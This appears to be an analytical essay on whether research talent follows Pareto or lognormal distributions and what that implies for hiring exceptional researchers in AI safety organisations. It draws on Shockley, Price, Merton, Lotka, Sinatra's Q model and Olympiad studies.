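# Pareto distributions of talent and the marginal impact of exceptional researchers in AI safety organisations

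## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Many of the people who fund and staff the field believe that a few researchers produce most of its value. Some of them conclude that an organisation should hire only the very best, and should leave a post empty rather than fill it with someone merely good. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds a version of this view. The fellowships that train newcomers often act in line with it, since many admit fewer than 3% of applicants and still leave places unfilled.

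The belief combines three claims. The first is that output differs so much between researchers that a small group accounts for most of the total. The second is that these differences come from the researchers themselves, and that an employer can detect them before hiring. The third is that an organisation that hires its top candidate ends up with far more output than if it had hired the next person on its list.

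Each of these can hold without the others. A lottery produces enormous inequality among ticket holders, but nobody can predict the winners. In chess, the inequality is large and the strongest players are easy to identify, yet a club that replaces the world's best player with the second best loses very little.

### The organisations and the size of the field

Four kinds of employer do most AI safety work. Companies that build AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy models under control. Universities have research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have set up institutes, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is among the largest.

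In September 2025 these organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff working on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, and at that rate would number around 750 in the autumn of 2026. These figures are rough, because they rest partly on guesses from organisations' websites and leave out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research without calling it that. The estimate for the Berkeley centre was 10 people, but a member of the centre counted 18.

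Conference papers suggest a larger population of AI safety researchers. ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, and a language model classified 999 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. Full text was available for 954 of these, and only about 150 of those had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most people who publish on AI safety therefore seem to work outside the dedicated organisations.

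The meaning of "the top 1%" depends heavily on the population. Among the technical staff of the dedicated organisations, it is six or seven people. Daniel and Todd illustrate the point with wealth in *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review for the effective altruism movement. The richest fifth of American billionaires hold about 88% of the wealth of all American billionaires but, by a crude estimate, at most 30% of the wealth of all Americans.

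### Normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions

Among 1,000 people who all reach some starting level of output, the number who reach twice that level, four times, eight times and so on falls at a different rate under each of the three distributions in this debate.

Under a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes human height, the number of people above a given level falls very quickly as that level rises. If the standard deviation is 30% of the mean, then out of 1,000 people above the mean, about one reaches twice the mean and nobody reaches four times the mean.

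A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution arises when many independent factors multiply. Its spread depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm. If sigma is 1, then out of 1,000 people above the median, about 488 reach twice the median, 166 reach four times and 38 reach eight times. Each doubling of the threshold removes a larger fraction of the people who remain.

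Under a Pareto distribution, the share of people above a level x falls as x to the power of minus alpha. Each doubling of the level therefore removes the same fraction of the people above it, and a smaller alpha means a more unequal distribution. At alpha = 2 each doubling leaves a quarter, so 1,000 people become 250, then 63, then 16. These counts stay below those of this particular lognormal until somewhere between 16 and 32 times the starting level. The two shapes differ mostly in the far tail, where there are few people to observe.

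A more useful number for a funder is the top share, the fraction of the total that the top 1% (or 10%, or 20%) of people hold. For a Pareto distribution the top fraction p holds

p^(1 − 1/α).

The threshold for entering the top fraction p is p^(−1/α) times the minimum. People above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. The overall mean is the same multiple of the minimum, so the factor cancels when the top group's total is divided by the overall total. The top group's share is therefore p × p^(−1/α), or p^(1 − 1/α). The formula requires an α above 1, because otherwise the mean is infinite and a share of the expected total is undefined.

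For a lognormal distribution the top fraction p holds

Φ(σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point on that curve with a proportion p above it (2.33 for the top 1%). Counting each person in proportion to output, instead of counting everyone once, moves the bell curve of the logarithms up by sigma standard deviations. The formula measures how much of the shifted curve lies above the old threshold.

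| Distribution | Top 20% hold | Top 1% hold | Top 0.1% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, alpha = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 38% |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 45% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Pareto, alpha = 3 | 34% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 1.68 | 80% | 26% | 8% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 1 | 56% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 0.5 | 37% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Lognormal, sigma = 0.1 | 23% | 1.3% | 0.14% |
| Normal, standard deviation 15% of the mean | 24% | 1.4% | 0.15% |

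A Pareto distribution with an alpha of about 1.16 produces the 80/20 rule, and its top 1% hold about half of the total. A lognormal distribution can also satisfy the 80/20 rule while its top 1% hold only a quarter. So even if a fifth of researchers do four-fifths of the work, that does not show whether the work comes from a handful of people or from a fairly broad upper tier.

People in this debate often call a distribution "heavy-tailed" without saying how heavy the tail is. Daniel and Todd use the term for any distribution with a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, which means that as a threshold rises, the people above it exceed it by a larger amount on average. Every lognormal distribution meets that definition, including the one with sigma = 0.1, where the top 1% hold 1.3% of the total. That is slightly less than under the bell curve in the last row, which is not heavy-tailed.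 The label alone is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about hiring, and one has to ask how heavy the tail is, as Daniel and Todd also advise.

In their own collection of cases, the share held by the top 1% varies widely. The top 1% of companies from Y Combinator, a start-up programme, held over 80% of the founders' equity, while the top 1% of earners worldwide received 21% of income in 2005.

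Daniel and Todd's figures for ordinary jobs, where they assume a bell curve, need a correction. They put the top 1% of workers at 3.7% of output in jobs such as cook and 3.0% in jobs such as mail carrier, but they report standard deviations of 32% and 19% of the mean for the same jobs. The top 1% of a bell curve average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the shares should be about 1.8% and 1.5%, half of what they give. The contrast between routine work and heavy-tailed fields is therefore sharper than they suggest.

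Fitted values of alpha also deserve some suspicion. Daniel and Todd describe an analysis of how long authors stay on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list. Two standard software packages, applied to the same data, gave alphas of 1.08 and 1.20 (the packages report 2.08 and 2.20 because they use the exponent of the density, which is alpha plus one). In the formula above, this small difference lowers the share of the top 1% from 71% to 46%.

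Ten people drawn at random from a profession will include nobody from its top 1% about nine times in ten, so a small organisation can learn little about the tail from its own experience.

### Output, success and what an employer could have known

All these shares describe ex-post performance, meaning what people achieved, luck included. An employer has to work with ex-ante performance, the part that somebody could have predicted. The two can differ greatly, even when the prediction is good.

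Suppose that output is lognormal with sigma = 1, so that the top 1% produce 9.2% of the total, and that an employer's ratings of candidates follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 with the logarithm of their later output. Forecasts based on these ratings are then lognormal with sigma = 0.5, and the 1% of candidates with the best forecasts will on average produce 3.4% of the total. With a correlation of 0.3, they will produce 2.1%. Since these candidates still produce two to three and a half times as much as the average candidate, there is good reason to select carefully, but much weaker reason to believe that a few identifiable people will produce most of the output.

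Output, the work a person produces, is also distinct from success, the attention or reward that work gets, such as citations, prizes or pay. If two groups publish nearly the same result a month apart, later writers may cite only the earlier paper, and the citation counts will then differ widely even though the work is almost the same. Daniel and Todd deliberately use "performance" for both output and success, so a top share from their review may describe either.

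The third quantity, and the one AI safety's funders care about most, is how much a piece of research reduces the danger from AI. Nobody has a direct measure of it, and it can be negative, for instance when a safety technique helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. The share produced by the top researchers then has no simple meaning, because the harm some researchers do shrinks the total, and the best few can account for more than 100% of it.

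### Average and marginal impact

A hypothetical nonprofit has five researchers. At the end of the year, a panel of peers scores their output at 100 points, with 50 for Ana and 50 for her four colleagues combined. Her lead is larger when measured by success, because her main paper drew 80% of the team's citations. But 20 of her points came from an experiment that she and her manager had expected to fail. When she was hired, a well-informed forecaster would have predicted 30 points for her and 24 for the runner-up.

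At the time of hiring, choosing Ana over the runner-up was thus worth 6 points a year, although she went on to produce half of the nonprofit's output. That difference is her marginal impact, the amount her presence adds to the total, given who else is there and who would otherwise have the job. It depends on her replaceability, meaning how close the next-best available candidate comes to matching her, and on her effect on colleagues. If her comments on drafts raise the others' output by 4 points a year, and the runner-up's would not have, her marginal impact rises to 10 points.

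The field as a whole may gain less than the nonprofit does. If Ana would otherwise have left AI safety, the field also gains 10 points. If she would otherwise have joined another safety group, and the runner-up now takes that job, the hire only changes which of them works where, and the field may gain nothing.

Even when talent is extremely unequal, the second-best candidate can be close to the best. Under a Pareto distribution, the ratio between the best and the second best in a random pool has the same distribution whatever the size of the pool, and its median is 2^(1/α). At α = 2, the best candidate typically beats the next by 41%. At α = 1.16, where 1% of people hold half the total, the typical lead is 82%, which is large but much smaller than the gap between the best candidate and the average one. These figures assume that the employer can rank the whole pool without error.

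A modest lead could be decisive in a field where researchers below some threshold of performance achieve nothing. Daniel and Todd raise the possibility, as a question for further research, that early-stage fields without settled questions or methods have such a threshold, and they name some areas of AI safety as candidates. If the top applicant clears the threshold and the runner-up falls just short, the organisation gains the top applicant's entire output by hiring them instead of the runner-up.

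## Theories of why research output is so unequal

How unequal a distribution is depends partly on how its causes combine. Suppose a researcher's yearly output is the sum of contributions from eight equally important skills, which vary independently from person to person. Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight would produce 50% more, but hardly anyone is, because most people are better than average at some skills and worse at others. These differences largely cancel out in the sum. If each skill has a standard deviation of 36% of its mean, total output has a standard deviation of only 13%. Output is then close to normally distributed, and the top 1% of researchers produce about 1.4% of the total.

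Margins in sport are often narrow. In the 2016 Olympic 100-metre final, Usain Bolt finished in 9.81 seconds and Justin Gatlin in 9.89. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*, contrasts such gaps with the enormous differences in how much scientists publish.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, proposed that the causes multiply. Shockley was a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for eugenics. He collected publication and patent counts from Bell Laboratories, government laboratories and universities, and found that they followed a lognormal distribution. Some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. To explain this, he listed what a person has to do to produce a paper:

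1. think of a good problem
2. make progress on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. find the determination to submit the paper
8. persist with the changes that the journal asks for

Shockley assumed that a researcher's publication rate is proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each of eight hurdles. Somebody who is 50% better at all eight would then publish 1.5^8, or about 25.6, times as much. Publication rates follow a lognormal distribution under this assumption because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms follows a bell curve.

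### Why multiplication is not enough

Output can still be spread fairly equally across researchers when it is the product of several factors. If output is the product of two traits that each vary as IQ scores do, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1% of researchers produce about 1.6% of the total, compared with 1.4% if output depended on only one of the traits. The table shows how this share changes with the number of factors, their spread and the correlation between them.

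| Factors that multiply | Top 1% produce |
|---|---|
| Two, each with a standard deviation of 15% of its mean | 1.6% |
| Eight, 15%, independent | 2.8% |
| Eight, 15%, correlated at 0.5 | 7.6% |
| Eight, 36%, independent | 9% |

The last row is close to the lognormal distribution with sigma = 1 from the previous section. That distribution fits Shockley's observation well, since a researcher at its 97.5th percentile publishes about fifty times as much as one at the 2.5th. If the factors were independent and varied by only 15%, it would take about 45 to produce the same inequality. Shockley's explanation therefore works only if people differ a good deal at each step, or if people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Counts of papers and patents are not enough to determine whether either is true.

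The gap between researchers also has a ceiling, because nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100% of the time. The 25-fold example works only if an ordinary researcher clears each hurdle at most two-thirds of the time, and so finishes no more than 4% of the projects they start. If ordinary researchers cleared each hurdle 90% of the time, they would finish 43% of their projects, and a flawless colleague who started the same number would publish only 2.3 times as much. The same limit applies to "o-ring production", which 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* lists among the sources of heavy tails. The term refers to tasks that fail if any single step fails, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did because of a faulty seal. In such tasks, a slightly better chance at every step can make success much more likely only if failure is common to begin with.

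The factors could be a researcher's circumstances rather than personal abilities. One reader of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, pointed out that progress on a problem depends on getting funding and being able to set up the right experiments. A lognormal distribution could arise from differences in grants and equipment just as well as from differences in talent.

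### Cumulative advantage

Success can also lead to more success. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1968) drew on interviews in which Nobel laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for joint papers and for discoveries that several people make independently. He named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. In one case, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a manuscript that was missing its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that the author was Lord Rayleigh, an eminent physicist.

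Merton admitted that the evidence about editors and referees was mostly anecdotal. These cases also concern success more than output. So does the superstar effect, the economist Sherwin Rosen's account of how small differences in ability become large differences in pay. But recognition can also raise output, because it brings a scientist better facilities.

This process can produce a large gap between two papers of equal quality. Suppose each paper starts with one citation, counting its publication as the first, and every new citation goes to one of the two with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. Each paper has an even chance of getting the first new citation. If paper A gets it, A has a two-in-three chance of getting the next one, and if A gets that too, its chance rises to three in four. After ten new citations, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so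 there is a 36% chance that one paper has received at least nine of them. If each new citation were an independent coin toss, that chance would be 2%.

The economist Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a process of this kind leads to a power law, the form that the tail of a Pareto distribution takes, if newcomers keep arriving. Derek de Solla Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, applied the idea to science. Suppose that each new paper cites c earlier ones on average, and let f(n) be the share of papers with n citations, again counting publication as the first. Papers move from n − 1 citations to n, and from n to n + 1, at rates proportional to the citations they already have. For the shares to stay constant as the literature grows, they must satisfy

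f(n) = f(n − 1) × (n − 1)/(n + 1 + 1/c).

For large n this is a power law with alpha = 1 + 1/c. If each new paper cites one earlier paper, alpha is 2. Two-thirds of papers are then never cited by another paper, and the top 1% hold about 26% of all citations, even though every paper is equally good. The most cited papers lead because of luck and early publication.

Price also described a version with urns, each of which can stand for a researcher's career. Each urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing a red ball counts as a success and adds another red ball to the urn, while drawing a black ball ends the game. Half the urns produce no successes, but two-thirds of the rest produce a second success, and three-quarters of those produce a third. Out of 1,000 identical urns, about 100 produce at least nine successes and about 10 produce at least 99.

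### Different causes, similar curves

We can't reliably infer multiplying skills from a lognormal curve or accumulating advantage from a power law. *Productivity of a Scientist* warns that telling the two curves apart often takes a large amount of data. The mechanisms also overlap, since the same growth process can produce either curve. If researchers' output grows by a random percentage each year, a group with equally long careers ends up with a lognormal distribution, but if their careers end at random times, the same growth can produce a Pareto tail.

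Theorists have disagreed about how to explain the same publication records. Zener (1970) used a theory of how people respond to their environment to interpret publication counts, including Shockley's. Price dismissed both Zener's and Shockley's accounts as "pseudo-derivations" and preferred cumulative advantage as an explanation.

Price's model implies that citation counts over longer periods should have a smaller alpha, and his own test found values of about 4.0 for a quarter, 2.3 for a year and 1.4 for five years. This supports the model, but lasting differences in quality could produce the same pattern. If each paper attracted citations at a constant rate, and these rates followed a lognormal distribution, the curve would also look flatter over longer periods, because ten citations in three months would put a paper much further into the tail than ten citations in five years.

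Lifetime totals may exaggerate the differences between researchers that matter to an employer, who pays for work by the year. Price cited a study he had done with Suha Gürsey, which found that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how many years they keep publishing. Perhaps two-thirds of authors publish once and then stop. But Shockley's fifty-fold gap was in rates, so career length cannot explain all the inequality.

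To separate ability from luck, researchers can follow the same people across many papers, as Roberta Sinatra and colleagues did when they modelled scientists' careers, or give many people the same task. Comparing how much each person has produced at one point in time is not enough.

### What the theories imply for hiring

If the eight skills added up, the best of 100 applicants would typically outperform the second best by about 3%, and a strength in one skill could make up for a weakness in another. There would then be little reason to insist on the very best candidate. If the skills multiplied, the typical lead would be about 30%. Shockley noticed that the best-paid researchers earned only 50–100% more than their peers, while their output could be many times higher. He concluded that a laboratory could gain by hiring a few stars, even at much higher salaries.

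Because Shockley's steps multiply, a weakness at one of them can also greatly reduce a researcher's output. A researcher who is 50% better than an ordinary colleague at seven of the steps, but only a tenth as good at the eighth, publishes 1.7 times as much as that colleague. If an ordinary colleague took over the eighth step, the figure would rise to 17, minus an allowance for the colleague's time. Several readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* raised this possibility. A brilliant researcher who never finishes a paper may therefore contribute little alone but a great deal in the right team.

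An employer can act on these differences only if it can see them in advance. Suppose interviews and work tests reveal two of the eight skills perfectly and nothing about the other six. If the skills are independent and vary equally, the ratings correlate at 0.5 with the logarithm of output, as in the previous section's example. The 1% of candidates with the highest ratings then produce less than half as much as the 1% who turn out to be most productive.

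Under cumulative advantage, a good track record can predict success even if it doesn't reflect ability. One of Price's urns that has had eight successes has a 90% chance of another, while a new urn has a 50% chance, although both started out identical. An employer would find that past hires with strong records did better and might credit their talent, but a newcomer with the same funding, students and reputation might have done just as well. The employer's gain from hiring the established researcher then depends on whether those advantages carry over to the new job.

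In Merton's figures, six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel Prizes came from them. These universities may have attracted the most talented students or given their students better opportunities. Early luck can also turn into real ability. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked under other laureates when young, and laureates typically said this training taught them research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. An employer would be right to value that skill, but a field could also get more of it by giving more newcomers good mentors.

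Merton also reported that the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other people made independently, and that it took 30 other scientists to contribute what he did. Science would probably have had those discoveries without him, though perhaps later.

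## Publication and citation records of scientists

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka published counts of papers by several thousand chemists and physicists. The number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. Under this law, for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to about 1.64, authors with a single paper make up 1/1.64 of the total, or 61%. About 6% have ten or more.

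If the number of authors with n papers falls as 1/n², the share with at least n papers falls roughly as 1/n, a power law with an alpha of 1. At that value, the share of papers written by the most prolific authors depends on how many papers one person can write. If nobody can write more than 100 papers, the top 1% of authors write 19% of all papers. If the limit is 1,000, they write 38%.

Lotka's counts covered anyone who had published, and many of the authors with one paper were probably students or practitioners who never worked as researchers. An organisation filling a research post needs to know how much working researchers differ from each other, and that difference could be much smaller than the one in Lotka's counts.

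### The dispute over the curve

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged workplace psychologists' long-held assumption that performance follows a bell curve, using 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The largest group was 490,185 researchers in 54 academic fields. For each field, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the articles each author published between January 2000 and June 2009 in the five journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. Every co-author got full credit for an article.

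They then fitted a bell curve and a Pareto distribution to each field's counts and compared the fits using chi-square, which is larger when the observed numbers are further from the predicted ones. The Pareto distribution fitted better in all 54 fields, with an average chi-square of about 24,000, compared with 44 trillion for the bell curve. In agriculture, a bell curve predicts about 35 authors with ten or more articles, but there were 460.

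The Pareto distribution fitted better than the bell curve, but the bell curve was a weak alternative. Everyone in the sample had at least one article, yet a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the agriculture data (1.91 and 2.54 articles) puts 36% of authors below one. The Pareto distribution also fitted badly. When a curve describes the data correctly, chi-square is about as large as the number of groups in the comparison, which for counts of papers would be in the tens or low hundreds. The Pareto distribution's chi-square was above 1,000 in every field. Lotka's law predicts about 1,600 agricultural authors with ten or more articles, more than three times the actual number.

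Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law*, argued that the original conclusion did not follow from its premises, because data can be very far from normally distributed without following a Pareto distribution. They compared the normal and Pareto distributions with the lognormal, which the original analysis had left out.

In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) attributed highly skewed distributions to the way performance is measured. They argued that a measure can reveal the shape of job performance only if it meets seven conditions. It must reflect behaviour, combine several behaviours, include the full range of performers and the full range of performance, cover a fixed period, compare people in similar jobs, and not be distorted by motivation. In data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics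 and computer simulations, a highly skewed curve often fitted better when a measure failed one or more conditions, while the bell curve fitted better when measures came closer to meeting them.

Leaving out part of a population can by itself turn a bell curve into a distribution with most people at the bottom and steadily fewer at each higher level. This happens, for example, when the data include only people above the average, which removes the left half of the curve. Counts of articles in five leading journals have this problem because they omit authors who never publish in those journals.

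But the objection matters less for research than for most jobs, because a research organisation cares more about results than behaviour. If two researchers work equally well on two problems and only one problem turns out to have a solution, their results will differ far more than their behaviour.

Aguinis later revised the original conclusion. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions on 229 samples covering about 625,000 people in many occupations. Their method, "distribution pitting", eliminates the distributions that fit the data worse and uses decision rules to choose among any that remain. In 75% of the samples, they selected a distribution with an exponential tail, either an exponential distribution or a power law that falls off exponentially at high values.

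The shape of the distribution makes a large difference to the top share. Under a plain exponential distribution, the top 1% hold 5.6% of the total. Joo and colleagues illustrate a pure power law with 1,000 simulated people and an alpha of 0.5. In their example, the top 10% hold 99.5% of the total and the best person produces more than seven times as much as the second best, a degree of concentration that few occupations seem to show.

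Joo and colleagues also link each shape to a cause. They take an exponential tail as a sign that people add to their output at steady but different rates, in which case a person's past rate would predict their future output. But the shape of a curve is weak evidence of its cause, as the rival theories of Shockley and Price showed.

### Why the shape is hard to determine

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the tail of a Pareto distribution is a straight line, while the tail of a lognormal distribution bends downwards. A lognormal with a large sigma bends so slowly that it looks almost straight except in the far tail.

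Suppose the output of 1,000 researchers is lognormal with sigma = 1, and an analyst studies the 100 most productive. About 24 of them produce at least twice as much as the person at the bottom of this group. A Pareto distribution with an alpha of 2.05 also gives 24. The two curves then make the following predictions:

| Of the top 100 researchers, number producing at least | Lognormal, sigma = 1 | Pareto, alpha = 2.05 |
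|---|---|---|
| Twice the group's minimum | 24 | 24 |
| Four times | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Eight times | 0.4 | 1.4 |

An analyst who finds five people above four times the minimum, and one above eight times, cannot tell which of the two curves produced them. With 100,000 researchers, the curves would predict about 380 and 580 people above four times the minimum, a large enough difference to tell them apart. AI safety's dedicated organisations have far too few researchers to distinguish the curves from their own records.

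The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2021) warns that many papers get this comparison wrong. It says that several curves often fit about equally well and that, if anything, lognormal distributions usually seem to fit better. Daniel and Todd give little weight to the dispute among psychologists because they doubt the statistical methods behind its more specific claims and consider its general conclusion, that the shape depends on the job, obvious. Which curve fits best matters little to an employer choosing among a few hundred candidates, but much more to someone searching among hundreds of thousands of people for a single extraordinary one.

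### Separating the scientist from the luck

None of these studies shows whether the people at the top would reach it again. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, addressed this by following the same scientists across many papers. Of the 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, they kept 2,887 with careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and no gap of more than about five years between papers. They measured a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication.

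Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his first paper. John Fenn did the work that won him the prize in chemistry late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their most cited paper in their first 20 years, but that is because of when they write their papers. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers and kept the publication dates the same, the timing of the most cited paper hardly changed.

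Sinatra and colleagues found that luck and the number of papers written could not fully explain scientists' citation records, even though highly cited papers fall at random points within a career. They tested a model in which all scientists' papers draw their citations from the same distribution, so that scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model predicted the wrong relationship between how many papers a scientist writes and how often their most-cited paper is cited. It also could not explain why scientists with the most-cited single papers tended to have other well-cited papers.

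Their second model gives each scientist a fixed personal factor, Q. The citations of a paper are

c = Q × p,

where p is the paper's luck, drawn afresh each time from a distribution that is the same for everyone. If two scientists each draw a p of 10, and their Qs are 1.5 and 3, their papers get 15 and 30 citations. This model reproduced both patterns that the first one missed.

In the fitted model, Q, p and the number of papers, N, each follow a lognormal distribution. The variances of their logarithms are 0.21 for Q, 0.93 for p and 0.33 for N. The variance of log citations across papers is 0.21 + 0.93 = 1.14, of which Q accounts for 18% and p, the luck term, for 82%.

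"Luck" here covers everything that differs between a scientist's papers, including the topic, the timing and the co-authors. The scientist controls some of this. But a scientist who consistently picks better topics than others will have a higher Q, so research taste is part of the personal factor to the extent that it shows up in citations.

Over a career, luck mostly averages out. For a scientist with 28 papers, the median in the fitted model, it contributes about 7% of the variance in the logarithm of total citations. The number of papers contributes 43%, Q contributes 27%, and the tendency of scientists with a high Q to write more papers contributes the remaining 23%. The figures imply a correlation of 0.34 between the logarithms of Q and the number of papers, though Sinatra and colleagues call this tendency slight.

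In the same model, expected total citations are proportional to N × Q, so doubling either one doubles the total. Daniel and Todd conclude that total citations differ mainly because of Q, since it improves every paper, but this does not follow, because N varies more than Q does. Q matters more for the single best paper. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, and another 100 papers would raise that by only seven. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers would get about 250, and doubling the number of papers would add more than 50.

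However, only one scientist in 740 reaches a Q of 10 under the fitted distribution, which is about four times the median Q.

### How unequal the personal factor is

Daniel and Todd used the fitted model to compute the top scientists' share of each quantity. Total citations have no simple formula in this model, so for those they simulated 100 samples of a million scientists.

| Quantity | Top 10% hold | Top 1% hold | 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
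|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, by paper | 38% | 8.7% | 9.4 |
| Citations over a career | 34% | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Papers over a career | 24% | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Personal factor Q | 21% | 3.1% | 2.9 |

Total citations combine the other three quantities. A scientist at the 99th percentile of total citations has 7.5 times as many as the median scientist, but one at the 99th percentile of Q would get only 2.9 times as many as the median scientist from the same number of papers. An organisation that looks only at citation totals will therefore overestimate how much more its best candidates achieve per piece of work than ordinary ones. Among 100 scientists drawn at random from this population, the highest Q is typically about 13% above the second highest.

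These inequalities are moderate. In the above-average half of a bell curve, the top 1% of people hold 3.6% of the total, measured from the average. The top 1% of scientists hold a smaller share of Q and a similar share of papers. Daniel and Todd also caution that Sinatra and colleagues never tested the lognormal distribution against other heavy-tailed ones, so the model is weak evidence about people more extreme than those in the data.

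Restricting the data to long careers has a large effect on these figures. The 2,887 scientists are 1.2% of the physicists in the original data, and they average about 33 papers each. If for each of them there were nine authors who wrote two papers and then left, each group of ten would write about 51 papers. The top 1% of this larger population would be the top 10% of the long-career scientists, who write 24% of the long-career papers and would therefore write about 16% of all papers. The top 1%'s share would be four times what it is among long-career scientists alone, only because the population would include more people who publish little.

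The restriction probably also narrows the range of Q. Sinatra and colleagues found that physicists whose first ten papers were better cited stayed in academia slightly longer. This suggests that some physicists with a low Q left before they could enter the sample. Applicants for a research job include such people, so they probably differ more in Q than the table suggests. For an employer, the 16% figure overstates how much researchers differ, because much of it reflects how long people kept publishing.

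Measured inequality also depends on which journals are included and how papers are counted. Daniel and Todd report figures for authors who published in *Nature* between 1958 and 2008, dividing credit for each paper among its co-authors. Among the roughly 8% of authors with credit for at least one full paper, the top 1% held 14% of the papers. Among authors with roughly above-average citations, the top 1% held 26% of the citations. The top 1% of mathematicians with at least 133 publications wrote only 4% of that group's papers. Daniel and Todd suspect that more selective populations tend to be more unequal, but the figure for mathematicians shows that this does not always hold.

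### How well early papers predict later ones

Q is useful to an employer only if it is stable and can be estimated early in a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain. Daniel and Todd point to one complication. A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues found "hot streaks", short periods in which a scientist's work has unusually high impact. These streaks begin at random points in a career, so they don't help an employer choose when to hire.

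Q is estimated from the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, so one hugely successful paper has little effect on the estimate. The fitted variances show how quickly the estimate improves with more papers. The last column below gives the share of later citations that would go to the 1% of scientists with the highest forecasts if everyone then wrote the same number of papers.

| Papers observed | Correlation between the estimate and log Q | Share going to the 1% with the best forecasts |
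|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2.8% |
| Q known exactly | 1.00 | 3.1% |

Five papers are thus enough for a reasonable estimate of a scientist's Q, and twenty for a good one. Sinatra and colleagues put the error below 10% after 20 papers, but the spread of luck in their model suggests it is closer to 20%. Either way, the highest forecasts are two to three times the average, because Q does not vary more than that.

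The table assumes that the model is correct, and tests on real careers gave weaker results. Sinatra and colleagues used the early papers of scientists with at least 100 publications to predict how their h-index would later grow. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. When the prediction was based on the first 20 papers, the h-index at 40 papers fell within two standard deviations of it for 71% of scientists, compared with about 95% for a well-calibrated forecast. Daniel and Todd note that by 70 papers the forecasts were off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of scientists. The forecasts also succeeded partly because old papers continue to collect citations, which is easier to predict than the quality of new work.

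The model did better at identifying Nobel laureates. Ranking physicists by Q placed laureates nearer the top than ranking them by total citations, best paper or h-index. Number of papers was the worst guide. Estimates of Q from the first six, ten or fifteen years of a career also beat the other measures, and the longer records worked best. But the method counts citations ten years after publication, so an employer could not use the first six years of someone's papers until sixteen years after that person's career began. Few AI safety researchers have a record that old, and the method cannot be used to assess junior candidates.

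### Mathematical Olympiad scores

Test results are available much sooner than publication and citation records. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. The study matched their scores to doctorates, publications, citations and prizes in mathematics up to 2015. The sample includes people who achieved nothing in the field, because it was drawn from contestants rather than from successful mathematicians.

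Contestants with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, published more and were cited more. In a 2018 draft that Daniel and Todd quote, each additional point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. By that estimate, a contestant with 35 points would have about 1.7 times as many publications and 2.4 times as many citations as one with 15.

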